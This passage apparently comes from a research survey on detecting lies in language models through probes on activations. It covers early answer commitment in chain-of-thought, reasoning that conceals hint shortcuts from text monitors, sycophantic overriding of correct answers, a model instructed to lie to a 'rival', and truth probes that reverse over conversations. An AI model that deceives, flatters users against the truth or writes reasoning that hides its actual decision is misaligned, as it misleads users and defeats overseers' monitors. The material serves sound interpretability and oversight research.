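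In one of their examples, DeepSeek-R1 had to say what "New World Order" meant, and the probe was over 90% confident from the first step. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. In another example, a question about Python, the probe first predicted the answer for Python 2. It switched at about the point where the model wrote that the question was about Python 3.

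Steps like that one, where a model backtracks or has a sudden realisation, are a natural place to look for honest reasoning. According to the paper's abstract, they occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts, but the reported rates differ by less than that suggests. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, they made up 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe stayed above 90% confidence throughout, and 4.5% in the rest. The timing also varied. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in writing soon after a shift in the probe, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS the text tended to change first. Backtracking is therefore some evidence that the model was unsure at some point in the response, but it doesn't show when the model changed its answer.

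If the answer is settled early, stopping the model early should reduce accuracy only a little. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer. On MMLU-Redux, this kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% kept the same share of accuracy and saved 50% of the tokens.

Linear probes on a single token, which most lie detectors use, did little better than chance at predicting the final answer from arbitrary points in the reasoning. When such a probe fails, the information may simply be at other tokens. Within the DeepSeek-R1 family, the answer to an MMLU-Redux question was readable earlier in the largest model than in the smaller ones, probably because a larger model can recall more without working anything out. As models improve, they may be able to answer more questions by recall.

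### A sharp boundary partway through

Scalena and colleagues found that models tend to commit to an answer in a single step. They tested three models on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions, forcing an answer after each sentence of reasoning. In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to one set of mathematics problems, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The timing of the largest jump depended mostly on the model. It came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in Gemma-4-26B and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b.

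Scalena and colleagues tested whether the text after this boundary matters by changing some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition problems and forcing a new answer. In one condition, they kept only the reasoning up to the boundary and changed numbers there. In the other, they kept all the reasoning and changed numbers only after the boundary.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer survives, changes before the boundary | Answer survives, changes after it |
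|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is a little uneven, because with late changes the intact derivation was still in the model's context. It shows that the early part is enough to produce the answer, but not that the later part has no effect, since corrupting it at the higher rate changed more than a quarter of the answers.

The boundary can also be detected from activations. A small attention probe trained on one set of mathematics problems detected it within two sentences in 92% of gpt-oss-20b's solutions and 98% of Qwen3-14B's, but only 62% of Gemma's. Stopping the model there cut its reasoning by up to 55%. However, accuracy on logic puzzles fell from 97% to 86%, so in some of those cases further reasoning would have helped.

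Boppana and colleagues attribute the timing of commitment to difficulty, while Scalena and colleagues think the model family matters more. The two groups may disagree partly because Scalena and colleagues dropped every question the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which removed the easy recall questions where Boppana and colleagues found the earliest commitment.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) puts the boundary later than studies that place it near the middle. It looks for the step after which further reasoning has no useful influence on the answer, and finds it about 70% to 100% of the way through. On school mathematics problems, it was the fifth of six steps. These chains were short, which leaves less room at the end for text that doesn't affect the answer.

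### Answers that appear only near the end

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained a small network to predict a model's final answer from its activations at each token. They covered 12 tasks, from general knowledge to many-step puzzles. In one task, parity, the model has to determine whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. All the digits are in the prompt, so a model could in principle work out the answer before it starts to write.

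The models the researchers tested did not plan ahead. In Qwen3-32B, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 after the model had counted the second-last digit, no better than chance, and 0.94 after the last one. The researchers also trained a smaller model on these tasks to see whether practice would teach it to plan ahead, and got almost the same result (0.51, then 0.97).

On general knowledge and common-sense questions, the probe's accuracy rose early, as it had for Boppana and colleagues. But Xu and colleagues describe this early signal as a vague impression of the answer, because on almost all tasks it was right less often than the same model answering directly without reasoning. Still, when Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning wherever the early signal was confident, its average accuracy hardly changed. It did this on 16% of the common-sense questions, 12% of the general knowledge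 questions and none of the parity problems.

*Why2Speak* (2026) finds a similar late rise when a model is deciding whether to act or abstain rather than solving a puzzle. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68, about the same as a text-only baseline (0.631). At the end of the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.976.

The November 2026 study *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* is harder to interpret. It tested versions of Olmo-3-7B on adding numbers of up to six digits. Probes applied at the end of the prompt and two-thirds of the way through the reasoning correctly predicted each digit of the sum 19% to 23% of the time, compared with 25% for always guessing the most common digit. Yet on another set of 100 shorter sums, the same models got 98% or 99% right when they had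 to answer at once. So these probes did not detect digits that the model could produce within a few tokens. Perhaps the model works out each digit only as it writes it, or perhaps it stores the answer in a form that a linear probe can't read.

The study also forced the models to answer at different points in their reasoning. They often answered correctly at the start, did much worse after the first few steps, and recovered near the end. Cutting a model off while it is adding up the tens column may just prompt it to give a partial result, so the drop doesn't show that the models had lost the answer. Their answers didn't stabilize until near the end, so the models committed late in these runs, even though the right answer was often available at the start. Any study that forces early answers can run into this problem.

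### Forcing an answer instead of probing for one

Forced answers need no trained probe. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used them to study an agent, a model that acts in an environment instead of answering questions. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a small grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At nearly 100,000 points in its reasoning, the researchers made it choose between left, right, up and down.

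The median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the model also stated its choice explicitly in the reasoning, the forced choice nearly always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens. The preference strengthened in the same way before the model first named the action, so the forced choice was not just repeating what the model had already written.

The model committed gradually here, whereas Scalena and colleagues describe a sharp boundary. Its preferred action changed six times on average before settling, and the average probability of the eventual action rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The task may explain the difference, since the model was choosing between four moves rather than solving a problem that depends on one decisive calculation.

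The text also changed after commitment. Okcu and colleagues grouped sentences by their activations and labelled the groups afterwards. Sentences that worked out or confirmed the action became more common, while sentences that read and reconstructed the map became rarer. Getting closer to the end did not fully explain this change, since one group made up 14.0% of the sentences at which commitment occurred but 5.9% of sentences at matching positions in the same decisions.

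The most worrying result for a lie detector is that facts about the grid became harder to read before the agent had even acted. Okcu and colleagues trained probes to read the agent's position and whether it held the key. At the end of the prompt, the position probe was exactly right 35% of the time and within one cell 96% of the time. At the end of the reasoning, these figures were 13% and 61%, and accuracy about the key had fallen from 100% to 89.5%. The model had not lost the information, however. Its answers to direct questions about its surroundings were right about 83% of the time both before and after commitment. The probes at the end of the reasoning read activations further from the map, so an auditor who wants to find out what information the model had about its situation may do better to probe at the end of the prompt.

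The model could also change its choice after committing to an action. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence asserting that the second-choice action was correct, the model switched to it every time if the probability of its eventual action was below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was 0.95 or more.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, used forced answers to look for reasoning that hides a shortcut. They gave Qwen2.5-3B 50 school mathematics problems, each with and without a hint that stated the answer. They cut the reasoning every 30 tokens and sampled five quick answers at each cut. The latency is the fraction of the reasoning completed when at least four of the five answers first match the model's final answer. Computing it does not require knowing the correct answer.

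The median latency was 0.727 without the hint and 0.032 with it, and it separated the two kinds of reasoning with an AUROC of 0.878. On the 40 problems that the model got right both with and without the hint, the AUROC was 0.931, so the measure was not just detecting wrong answers. Shen and colleagues had expected honest reasoning to show more reversals, but a measure of reversals did no better than chance (0.520).

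These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the hint was still in the prompt when the model had to answer early. The model could have copied the hint even if it would not have relied on it in a full solution. Short latency shows that the answer was available early, but not whether the model used a shortcut or found the problem easy. To tell the two apart, an auditor would need to know the usual latency for similar problems.

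### When the probe reads the next word

The most serious objection to decoding studies is that a probe may detect the next word rather than the model's eventual answer. When the model in the Canberra exchange reasons that "The capital is Canberra", its activations at "is" must contain the information it needs to write "Canberra". A probe trained to predict final answers might output "Canberra" there, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model had planned to be honest and then changed its mind.

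Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this by training two probes of the same kind at the same tokens, one to predict the next candidate the text would name and the other to predict the final answer. Their main task, DecisionDepth, is a set of artificial puzzles with several possible answers. They chose runs that ended correctly and read the activations just before the reasoning first named a wrong candidate, and before it had named the right one. They also used logic puzzles from a public benchmark, where the right answer may already have appeared in the text.

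| Model and task | Next candidate (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logic puzzles | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) |

The probes decoded the candidate that was about to appear, but decoded the final answer poorly or not at all. For Qwen3.5-4B on DecisionDepth, this result also held at lower layers, so it is not limited to the last layer, which mainly serves to produce the next word.

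A probe could also fail because it is too weak to find the answer. To check, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations. With the signal at a tenth of full strength, the probe's accuracy on the final answer rose from 0.221 to 0.317. So the probe could detect a weak signal of that kind, but the model might represent its answer in a form the probe misses.

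They then followed the final-answer probe through the moment when Qwen3.5-4B first writes the answer in its conclusion. Chance is about 0.18.

| Position | Accuracy on the final answer |
|---|---|
| 16 tokens before the answer | 0.182 |
| 4 tokens before | 0.393 |
| 1 token before | 0.857 |
| 2 tokens after | 0.389 |

Because of the rise, a strong reading just before the answer is poor evidence of an earlier decision. The fall matters just as much for studies of drift after the answer. Two tokens after the answer, the reading had fallen because the model was no longer about to write that word, not because its answer had changed. A study that compares the token before the answer with a token after it could find a large drop for this reason alone.

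However, the pattern reversed when Han and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions from MMLU with thinking switched on. They used an attention probe over all the earlier tokens, like the one in *Reasoning Theater*, and looked at points where the next option letter in the text differed from the final answer. The probe for the final answer beat always guessing the most common letter by 0.628 in accuracy, while the probe for the next letter beat it by only 0.230. The final answer was readable even before any letter had appeared in the text, with a gain of 0.402. So next-word prediction can't explain all the early readings on easy questions.

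Nobody knows what caused the reversal, because the model, the task, the probe type and the choice of tokens all changed together. Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors, but their probes for the next candidate failed to train properly on DecisionDepth under the new set-up. In an exploratory run on MMLU, the results for Qwen3.5-4B also favoured the final answer at one of the two layers tested, while the result at the other layer was unreliable. This makes the change of model a less likely explanation, which leaves the task, the probe type and the choice of tokens.

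If a probe finds an intermediate result before the model has written it, the model may have computed that number, or the number may just be in the question. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) examines cases where earlier work seemed to show sub-answers to arithmetic problems forming before the reasoning began. It finds that the probes could be reading digits copied from the question, and finds no firm evidence that the sub-answers were present that early.

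Training a second probe for the rival explanation at the same token addresses both problems. If the probe for the final answer does no better than one for the next word, or for a digit in the question, its reading is not evidence that the model has already decided on an answer.

### What an early answer implies about the reasoning after it

If a probe can decode the final answer at the start of the reasoning, and these rival explanations don't account for it, the text that follows may mislead readers about how certain the model is. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant, a reader would have thought the question was still open. A monitor that reads only the text would also detect the commitment late, and might mistake reasoning that justifies a chosen answer for a search for one.

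A model's stated reasons can be true even if a probe decodes the answer before the model writes them. In the *MicroLens* example, Gemma may have gone from the landmark to Australia and from Australia to Canberra within its layers, and then written down the same two steps. The written reasoning would then correctly describe how Gemma found the answer, even though it came afterward. Decoding the answer early isn't enough to distinguish this from an invented justification. A researcher would also have to show that the intermediate steps were present before Gemma wrote them and that the answer depended on them.

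The written reasoning can still change an answer that a probe can decode in advance. When the reasoning contained a mistake, the models that Cox and colleagues tested often gave a different answer from the one a probe had already decoded. The effect is even clearer in the Olmo study, which includes ten addition problems where one version of the model reached a wrong answer by reasoning, although both versions tested were right without it. Given that faulty reasoning to finish, one version repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the other seven times. An early reading predicts what the model will answer if its reasoning proceeds as usual.

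If a probe can decode the answer only late in the reasoning, that is better evidence that the model uses the reasoning to reach it. On parity, models are close to guessing without written reasoning, and the answer becomes decodable only once the count is complete, so they very probably get it from the written count. But a probe at the end of the reasoning can't confirm the model's stated reasons, because it may just be picking them up from the text the model has written, as *Why2Speak* points out.

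These results are all correlational. Cox and colleagues also changed many answers by pushing activations along their probe's direction, which suggests that the model uses the signal. But most of the other evidence that commitment matters comes from changing or cutting the text.

Predicting a model's answer also doesn't show whether the model is lying. On the 102 MMLU questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the final-answer probe from Han and colleagues predicted the model's own wrong letter 80% of the time and the correct letter 12% of the time. These were presumably honest mistakes, and none of these studies asked a model to lie. An auditor who learns from such a probe that the model will answer "Sydney" still needs another probe, trained on truth, to find out whether the model represents that answer as false.

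## Measurements at the answer tokens, by position and by layer

An auditor can apply a truth probe at any token of a reply, but how well it works depends on the token and the layer. Most of the evidence comes from research on hallucinations, a loose term for a model's errors. Probes in that research learn to separate right answers from wrong ones. They may partly detect that the model is unsure, but a model that lies on instruction need not be unsure.

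### The exact answer tokens

Earlier studies had mostly probed the last token of the prompt or the last token of the reply. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, compared these with the exact answer tokens, meaning the ones that would change whether the answer is correct if someone altered them. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford". They let four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer freely on ten datasets, and trained linear probes at each position to predict whether the answer was correct. These are the AUROCs for two of the models on three datasets:

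| Model and dataset | End of question | Exact answer | Last token of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Mistral 7B, pronouns | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B, pronouns | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

The signal was strong right after the prompt, weakened as the model began to write, peaked at the exact answer, then fell and partly recovered towards the end. Orgad and colleagues picked the best layer separately for each position, so the lower scores at the end don't come from using a layer chosen for another token. The signal was about as strong at the token just after the answer as at the answer itself, whereas the final-answer probe that Han and colleagues tested lost most of its accuracy within two tokens.

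The peak does not seem to reflect a single signal of truth. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, it rarely beat a simple measure based on the model's output probabilities. The exceptions were mostly pairs of datasets that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. An auditor who reads activations at the right token may therefore gain little if the probe was trained on a different kind of question.

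Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and chose the one that the probe rated most likely to be correct. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions, including some where the model usually gave a wrong answer. They conclude that a model can encode the right answer and still give a wrong one. Of their findings, this is the most relevant to lying, but the probe read each answer after the model had written it, and a model may recognise a right answer more easily than it can produce one.

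Later work has mostly accepted the result. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) starts from it and applies the same idea to the question, where the exact tokens might be "South Carolina" and "capital". Experiments that block attention can test how much of the signal at the answer comes from the question. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, object that finding the exact answer requires either the correct answer, which a detector doesn't have, or a second language model. This objection matters less for an auditor who asks a single pointed question, as in the Canberra exchange, where "Sydney" obviously carries the claim. Finding the right tokens would be much harder in a ten-page report with dozens of claims.

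### Why error signals fade within a wrong phrase

Many false claims run over several tokens, and the first token may be the most useful one to measure. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, used RAGTruth, a collection of model replies labeled to show which tokens are hallucinated. They recomputed the output probabilities for replies from Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2, with roughly 1,400 to 2,000 wrong spans for each model. One of their measures was entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible next token and the sum covers all of them. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and zero when one token has all of it.

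Entropy separated the first wrong token of a span from correct tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8 in all four models. For the later tokens, every measure was only slightly better than guessing. The median span was six to eight tokens long, so these measures could barely detect most wrong tokens.

The likely reason is that a model predicts each token from the ones before it. Suppose a model hasn't learned where a treaty was signed and gives four cities a probability of 0.25 each, for an entropy of about 1.39. If it happens to write "New", the next token is almost certainly "York", perhaps with a probability of 0.98, so the entropy falls to about 0.1 even though the answer is still wrong.

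Snel and Oh measured only output probabilities, which indicate how expected a token was, so the fall in entropy doesn't show that the model has lost track of the truth. They suspect that the effect of position would be even stronger in activations, which they left to later work. The scores in the table above give some reason to doubt this, since probes on activations still reached 0.71 to 0.86 at the last token of the reply. However, those probes classified the whole answer rather than single tokens, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

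Even at the first wrong token, the results varied a lot between replies. Uncertainty is also a poor sign of lying. By the time the model in the Canberra exchange reaches "is", it has already written that it will say Sydney, so it may give "Sydney" nearly all the probability. The entropy would then be close to zero at the token where the lie begins.

### The end of the first sentence

Wang and colleagues looked for a way to choose which token's activations to read without knowing the answer. They proposed the last token of the first sentence because models often answer in that sentence. A few simple rules can locate this token. They tested it on five sets of questions with a small neural network as the probe and limited each reply to 30 tokens.

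| Model | Average AUROC, last token of reply | Average AUROC, end of first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.725 | 0.875 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.853 | 0.869 |

The models gained such different amounts because they ended their replies differently. Mistral usually stopped after one sentence, so the two read points were often close together. Llama tended to continue to the length limit, and its extra text was poor. It gave the Ozark Mountains when asked where in Missouri a radio station was, then repeated itself. When asked whether two film-makers had the same nationality, it began with "No", said that both were American, and ended with "So the answer is yes".

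Llama's result is not evidence of post-answer drift, because a baseline that uses only the wording of answers, not activations, gained even more from cutting the text after the first sentence (from 0.620 to 0.819). Much of the problem was therefore in the text. In the film-makers example, the cut even changes which answer the reply gives. The practical advice still holds, because an auditor who always reads the last token will sometimes be reading rambling that has little to do with the claim. But a probe at the end of the first sentence would miss a lie in the third.

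### What the question alone gives away

A probe can often predict an error before the model has written anything. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) probed models with 7 to 70 billion parameters after the question and before the first token of the answer. They trained the probes on general trivia to predict whether the coming answer would be correct, and the probes also worked on other sets of factual questions. The probes predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence did.

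*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict a model's uncertainty instead of its correctness. Semantic entropy is the entropy of a model's answers after grouping them by meaning. If eight of a model's ten answers to a question mean Canberra and two mean Sydney, the semantic entropy is −0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2, or about 0.5. Measuring it directly takes many samples, whereas a probe needs only one pass through the model. The probes could predict semantic entropy from the middle to late layers, both at the last token of the prompt and at the second-to-last token of a finished answer.

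It makes sense that both read points work, because semantic entropy describes the range of answers a model might give to a prompt. It doesn't measure whether a particular answer is false. A model that answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten has a semantic entropy of zero, whether it is lying or honestly mistaken.

The finished answer adds information about the particular reply. In the results from Orgad and colleagues, AUROC was between 0.06 and 0.23 higher at the exact answer than at the end of the question, with the largest gains in mathematics. The gain fits the sampling argument, but these models always picked the most probable token, so it more likely comes from work that the model had not yet done when it finished reading the question.

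Both kinds of probe may owe part of their success to information that is visible without looking inside the model. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) asked models to write conclusions, then compared probes with ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. Two strong language models labelled the conclusions for correctness. Under a strict and a lenient standard, the visible features reached AUROCs of 0.947 and 0.970, while probes on a 4-billion-parameter model reached 0.818 and 0.837. The visible features did well because the models often failed by writing fragments. Before the answer, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length, beat every probe when tested on new kinds of problem.

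The problem did not show up with cruder labels, which counted an answer as correct based on keyword overlap. With those labels, probes and visible features scored about the same (0.856 and 0.870). The labels partly depended on surface features of the answer, so anything in the activations that tracked those features could predict them.

The activations may still contain more, but such experiments can't establish that they do. Lies should be a fairer test at the answer tokens, because "Sydney" is as complete and well formed as "Canberra". Before the answer, however, much the same problem applies to lie detectors, because a simple text filter could flag the travel firm's instructions in the prompt.

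### Different answers at different layers

In tests by Wang and colleagues, the best layer for detecting errors was always somewhere in the middle, but its position varied with the model and the questions. They suggest finding it through intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe how a layer's activations vary. Intrinsic dimension tends to peak in the middle layers and again, often higher, near the output, where they think detail about wording dominates.

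For Mistral, probing at the first substantial peak worked better than probing at the highest peak (0.853 against 0.807 at the last token). It was only slightly better than training a probe at every layer and keeping the one with the smallest error on held-out examples (0.846), so on questions like these the method mainly saves time.

Researchers have studied late-layer override mostly in cases of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users who are wrong. Their usual tool is the logit lens, which treats the activations of a middle layer as if they came from the last one:

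p = softmax(W · Norm(h))

Here h is the activation vector at the chosen layer, and Norm and W are the steps the model normally applies after its last layer to get a probability for each word.

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, seven models agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average. The study rates each option x at each layer by its decision score, (l(x) − min) / (max − min), where l(x) is the lens's raw score for that option, and min and max are the lowest and highest raw scores among the four options. If the raw scores for A to D are 2, 5, 1 and 4, the decision scores are 0.25, 1, 0 and 0.75. Without an opinion in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B came to favour the correct answer at around layers 16 to 19. With a wrong opinion, it didn't strongly favour the correct answer at any layer, so the word "overridden" in the title is a little misleading.

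Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, explain how this can happen. They used questions that the same Llama model answered correctly on its own but wrongly after a user wrote, for example, "I believe the answer is (B)". At the last token of the prompt, they copied each layer's activations, one layer at a time, from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and checked whether this restored the correct answer. As a control, they swapped the letters of two options without stating any opinion, which also changes the letter the model should give.

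In the control, copying had almost no effect before layer 17, but with an opinion in the prompt, it began to have an effect at about layer 12. The lens didn't pick this up, because it detects only answers that are nearly ready for output, and all four options stayed near 0.25 up to layer 16. So the opinion reaches this token several layers before any answer does, and then influences which answer the model retrieves. The attention heads that fetch the answer, at layer 17 and above, held whichever answer the model went on to give.

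This suggests that an auditor can't rely on reading a lower layer to find the truth. An auditor using the lens would see no answer below layer 17, and the early heads that Chen and colleagues identified mainly carried the user's opinion.

Pressure from other models takes effect at similar layers. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer. Llama switched to a wrong answer on 76% of 400 questions that it had answered correctly and with high confidence without those arguments. Copying in activations from a run without pressure had no effect at layers 10 to 12, but restored 97% of the lost confidence from layer 18 on. In 10 of 12 comparisons, models without any training to please users yielded to the pressure at least as often as models with it, so such training isn't the main cause.

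Kumarappan and Mujoo also trained probes on runs without pressure to identify the letter of the correct answer. Under pressure, the probes' accuracy at the last layer fell to 18.75%, and to 1.5% when the same arguments appeared as the model's own earlier messages. They conclude that the wrong answer had replaced the right one, because a signal that had only faded should leave accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing. But a probe for letters at the last layer mostly detects the letter that the model is about to write, and the probes' scores were close to the model's own accuracy in these cases, about 24% and 2%. The result confirms that the output changed, but not that the model had stopped representing the right answer as true.

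The layer where the wrong answer overtakes the right one differs between models. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a wrong answer suggested by a "board-certified physician" overtook the right one at layer 17 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, layer 28 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B, and layer 29 of 36 in Qwen3-8B. A probe may also work best at a different layer from the one where the model uses the information. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) distinguished three kinds of sycophancy best at layer 18, but removing the relevant activations there hardly changed the output. The same removal at layers 22 to 26 had about 80 times as much effect.

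A model's activations may still contain a sign that the user is wrong when the model gives the wrong answer. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranked attention heads in twelve models by how differently they responded to true and false statements, and again by how differently they responded to right and wrong opinions from a user. The two rankings shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B left its accuracy in judging facts at about 70% but raised its agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81%, so these heads evidently reduce such agreement.

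Pandey concludes that these models notice the error and agree anyway. The ranking is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it averages over all the prompts, and Gemma resisted in most of them. Pandey also used the lens to compare runs where a model resisted with runs where it gave in. The gap between them was widest before the last layer in Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, by 127% and 89%, but not in Llama 3.1 70B. Pandey takes the narrowing as a sign that the smaller models reach the right answer and then override it, but the runs that gave in may never have favoured the right answer. The shared heads are a better place to look for a lie signal than the lens, but they still need testing on individual cases of agreement.

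### Depth is not time

Late-layer override happens at a single token, while drift can appear only at later tokens. In most of these sycophancy studies, the wrong answer overtook the correct one at the token just before the answer, when the model had not yet written anything it might later defend. Researchers who read only an upper layer, and only after the answer, could mistake this override for post-answer drift. To distinguish the two, they would also need a reading from the same layer before the answer. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) measures both kinds of change, across the layers at the first output token and at intervals through the chain of thought.

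Both can occur together when a user objects to an answer. In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, the model first answered correctly, and the user then asked "Are you sure?" without suggesting an alternative. When the model changed its answer, only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same as for a stated opinion. Several of the other six encoded the original, correct answer just as the model was about to give a new one, and Chen and colleagues think these heads suppress it. The correct answer was therefore still readable at a late token, but the heads may have copied it from the model's first reply.

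*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) also traces such reversals to a few heads in the middle layers. Just before the second answer, these heads gave more weight to the user's disagreement and less to the earlier conversation.

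## Measurements repeated after the answer, over later turns

The most direct way to look for drift after an answer is to train a probe at one point, freeze its weights, and apply it again at later turns of the conversation. Two studies from 2026 did this, and in both the probe came to rate some false answers as more true than before. It is hard to tell whether the models' knowledge had changed or the probes had been measuring something else.

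### Why the probe stays frozen

If researchers trained a new probe at every turn, a change in the score might come from the new probe and not from the activations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. In its experiment, the system prompt gives Llama 3.1 8B a secret bit (0 or 1) and tells it to report the bit truthfully to an "ally" and falsely to a "rival". Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of these instructions, trained probes on conversations with the ally, and tested them on conversations with the rival. Across 14 of the versions, AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 when each version had its own probe, and from 0.875 to 1.000 when a single frozen probe from the remaining version scored all 14.

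For one of these versions, neither probe made a mistake on new ally conversations, but on the rival conversations the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one scored 0.986. Someone with only the new probe would have concluded that the prompt made the model hide the truth.

A frozen probe may no longer fit the activations if they change over later turns. When the model had to work out the bit from a comparison of two numbers, one frozen probe's score fell to 0.282, while a probe trained on that task reached 1.000. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) studies this kind of change by measuring the angle between a model's truth directions with and without added context. A change in a frozen probe's score may therefore mean that the model represents the statement differently, that the truth direction has turned, or that the probe was measuring something else all along,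 such as persistence in the invented example with two ingredients.

### Fitting a factuality direction

Lampinen and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, worked mainly with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They had a language model write yes-or-no questions about basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and about Gemma's identity, then rewrite each question so that the opposite answer was correct. This made "yes" and "no" correct equally often, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the word.

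They supplied both "Yes" and "No" as answers to every question and recorded Gemma's activations at the answer word. They fitted a logistic regression on 90% of the questions to separate factual answers from non-factual ones, and used the other 10% to choose the layer.

To summarise how well the regression separates the two kinds of answer, they compute a margin:

margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

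Here qᵢ is a question, aᵢ⁺ is its factual answer, aᵢ⁻ is the other answer, and φ is the regression's score before it is converted to a probability. Suppose the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" is "no", and "no" scores 2 while "yes" scores −1.5. This question then adds 3.5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 0.5, the question adds −1.5, and the regression now scores the wrong answer as more factual.

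Because the margin is a sum, it can be negative even if most questions still have positive differences. Three questions with differences of 3, 2 and −7 have a margin of −2, although only one has reversed. Lampinen and colleagues also plot factual and non-factual answers separately, and those plots show the reversals they report too.

The first test was a short script in which the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples follow, one of which places all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. A regression trained only on plain questions separated factual from non-factual answers less well after the announcement, and after the examples it rated the non-factual answers as more factual. A direction for ethics, fitted the same way, also reversed. The same thing happened in a second model, Qwen3 14B.

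Gemma was obeying the instruction, so the fall in its accuracy on the general questions, from 99.0% to 11.8%, doesn't show that it had forgotten basic science. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the regression had learned which answer was appropriate in the context, which in ordinary use is nearly always the true one. They therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, labelled by whether each answer was actually true, so that a single direction had to separate true answers from false ones in both settings. They used this more robust direction in their main experiments.

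### Conversations that reverse the reading

Lampinen and colleagues then replayed two conversations to Gemma. In one, part of a published exchange, another model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. At several points they appended a question with each possible answer and computed the margin.

In both conversations, the margin became negative for questions about the topic but stayed roughly the same for general ones. They also measured how often Gemma itself gave the factual answer:

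| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

Gemma's answers therefore changed along with its activations. By the end of the chakras conversation, it got every chakra question wrong, and the probe rated those wrong answers as the factual ones. Lie detectors are built for a different case, in which a model says one thing while its activations indicate another. The consciousness questions are also a weaker test of truth, because people disagree about some of the answers. The chakras conversation is better evidence, and Lampinen and colleagues included it partly for that reason.

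Gemma had written neither conversation. A similar conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself produced much the same results. This is expected, since the activations depend only on the text, whoever wrote it. The change therefore doesn't require the model to have chosen the earlier answers, so these experiments can't isolate any effect of choosing an answer.

The probe direction trained without the opposite-day data gave similar reversals, so adding that data had not protected against this kind of conversation. Lampinen and colleagues also tried Burns and colleagues' method for finding truth without labels. Of 100 runs, 70 worked well on plain questions, but many of those 70 did worse than chance on topic questions after a conversation, and often on general questions too.

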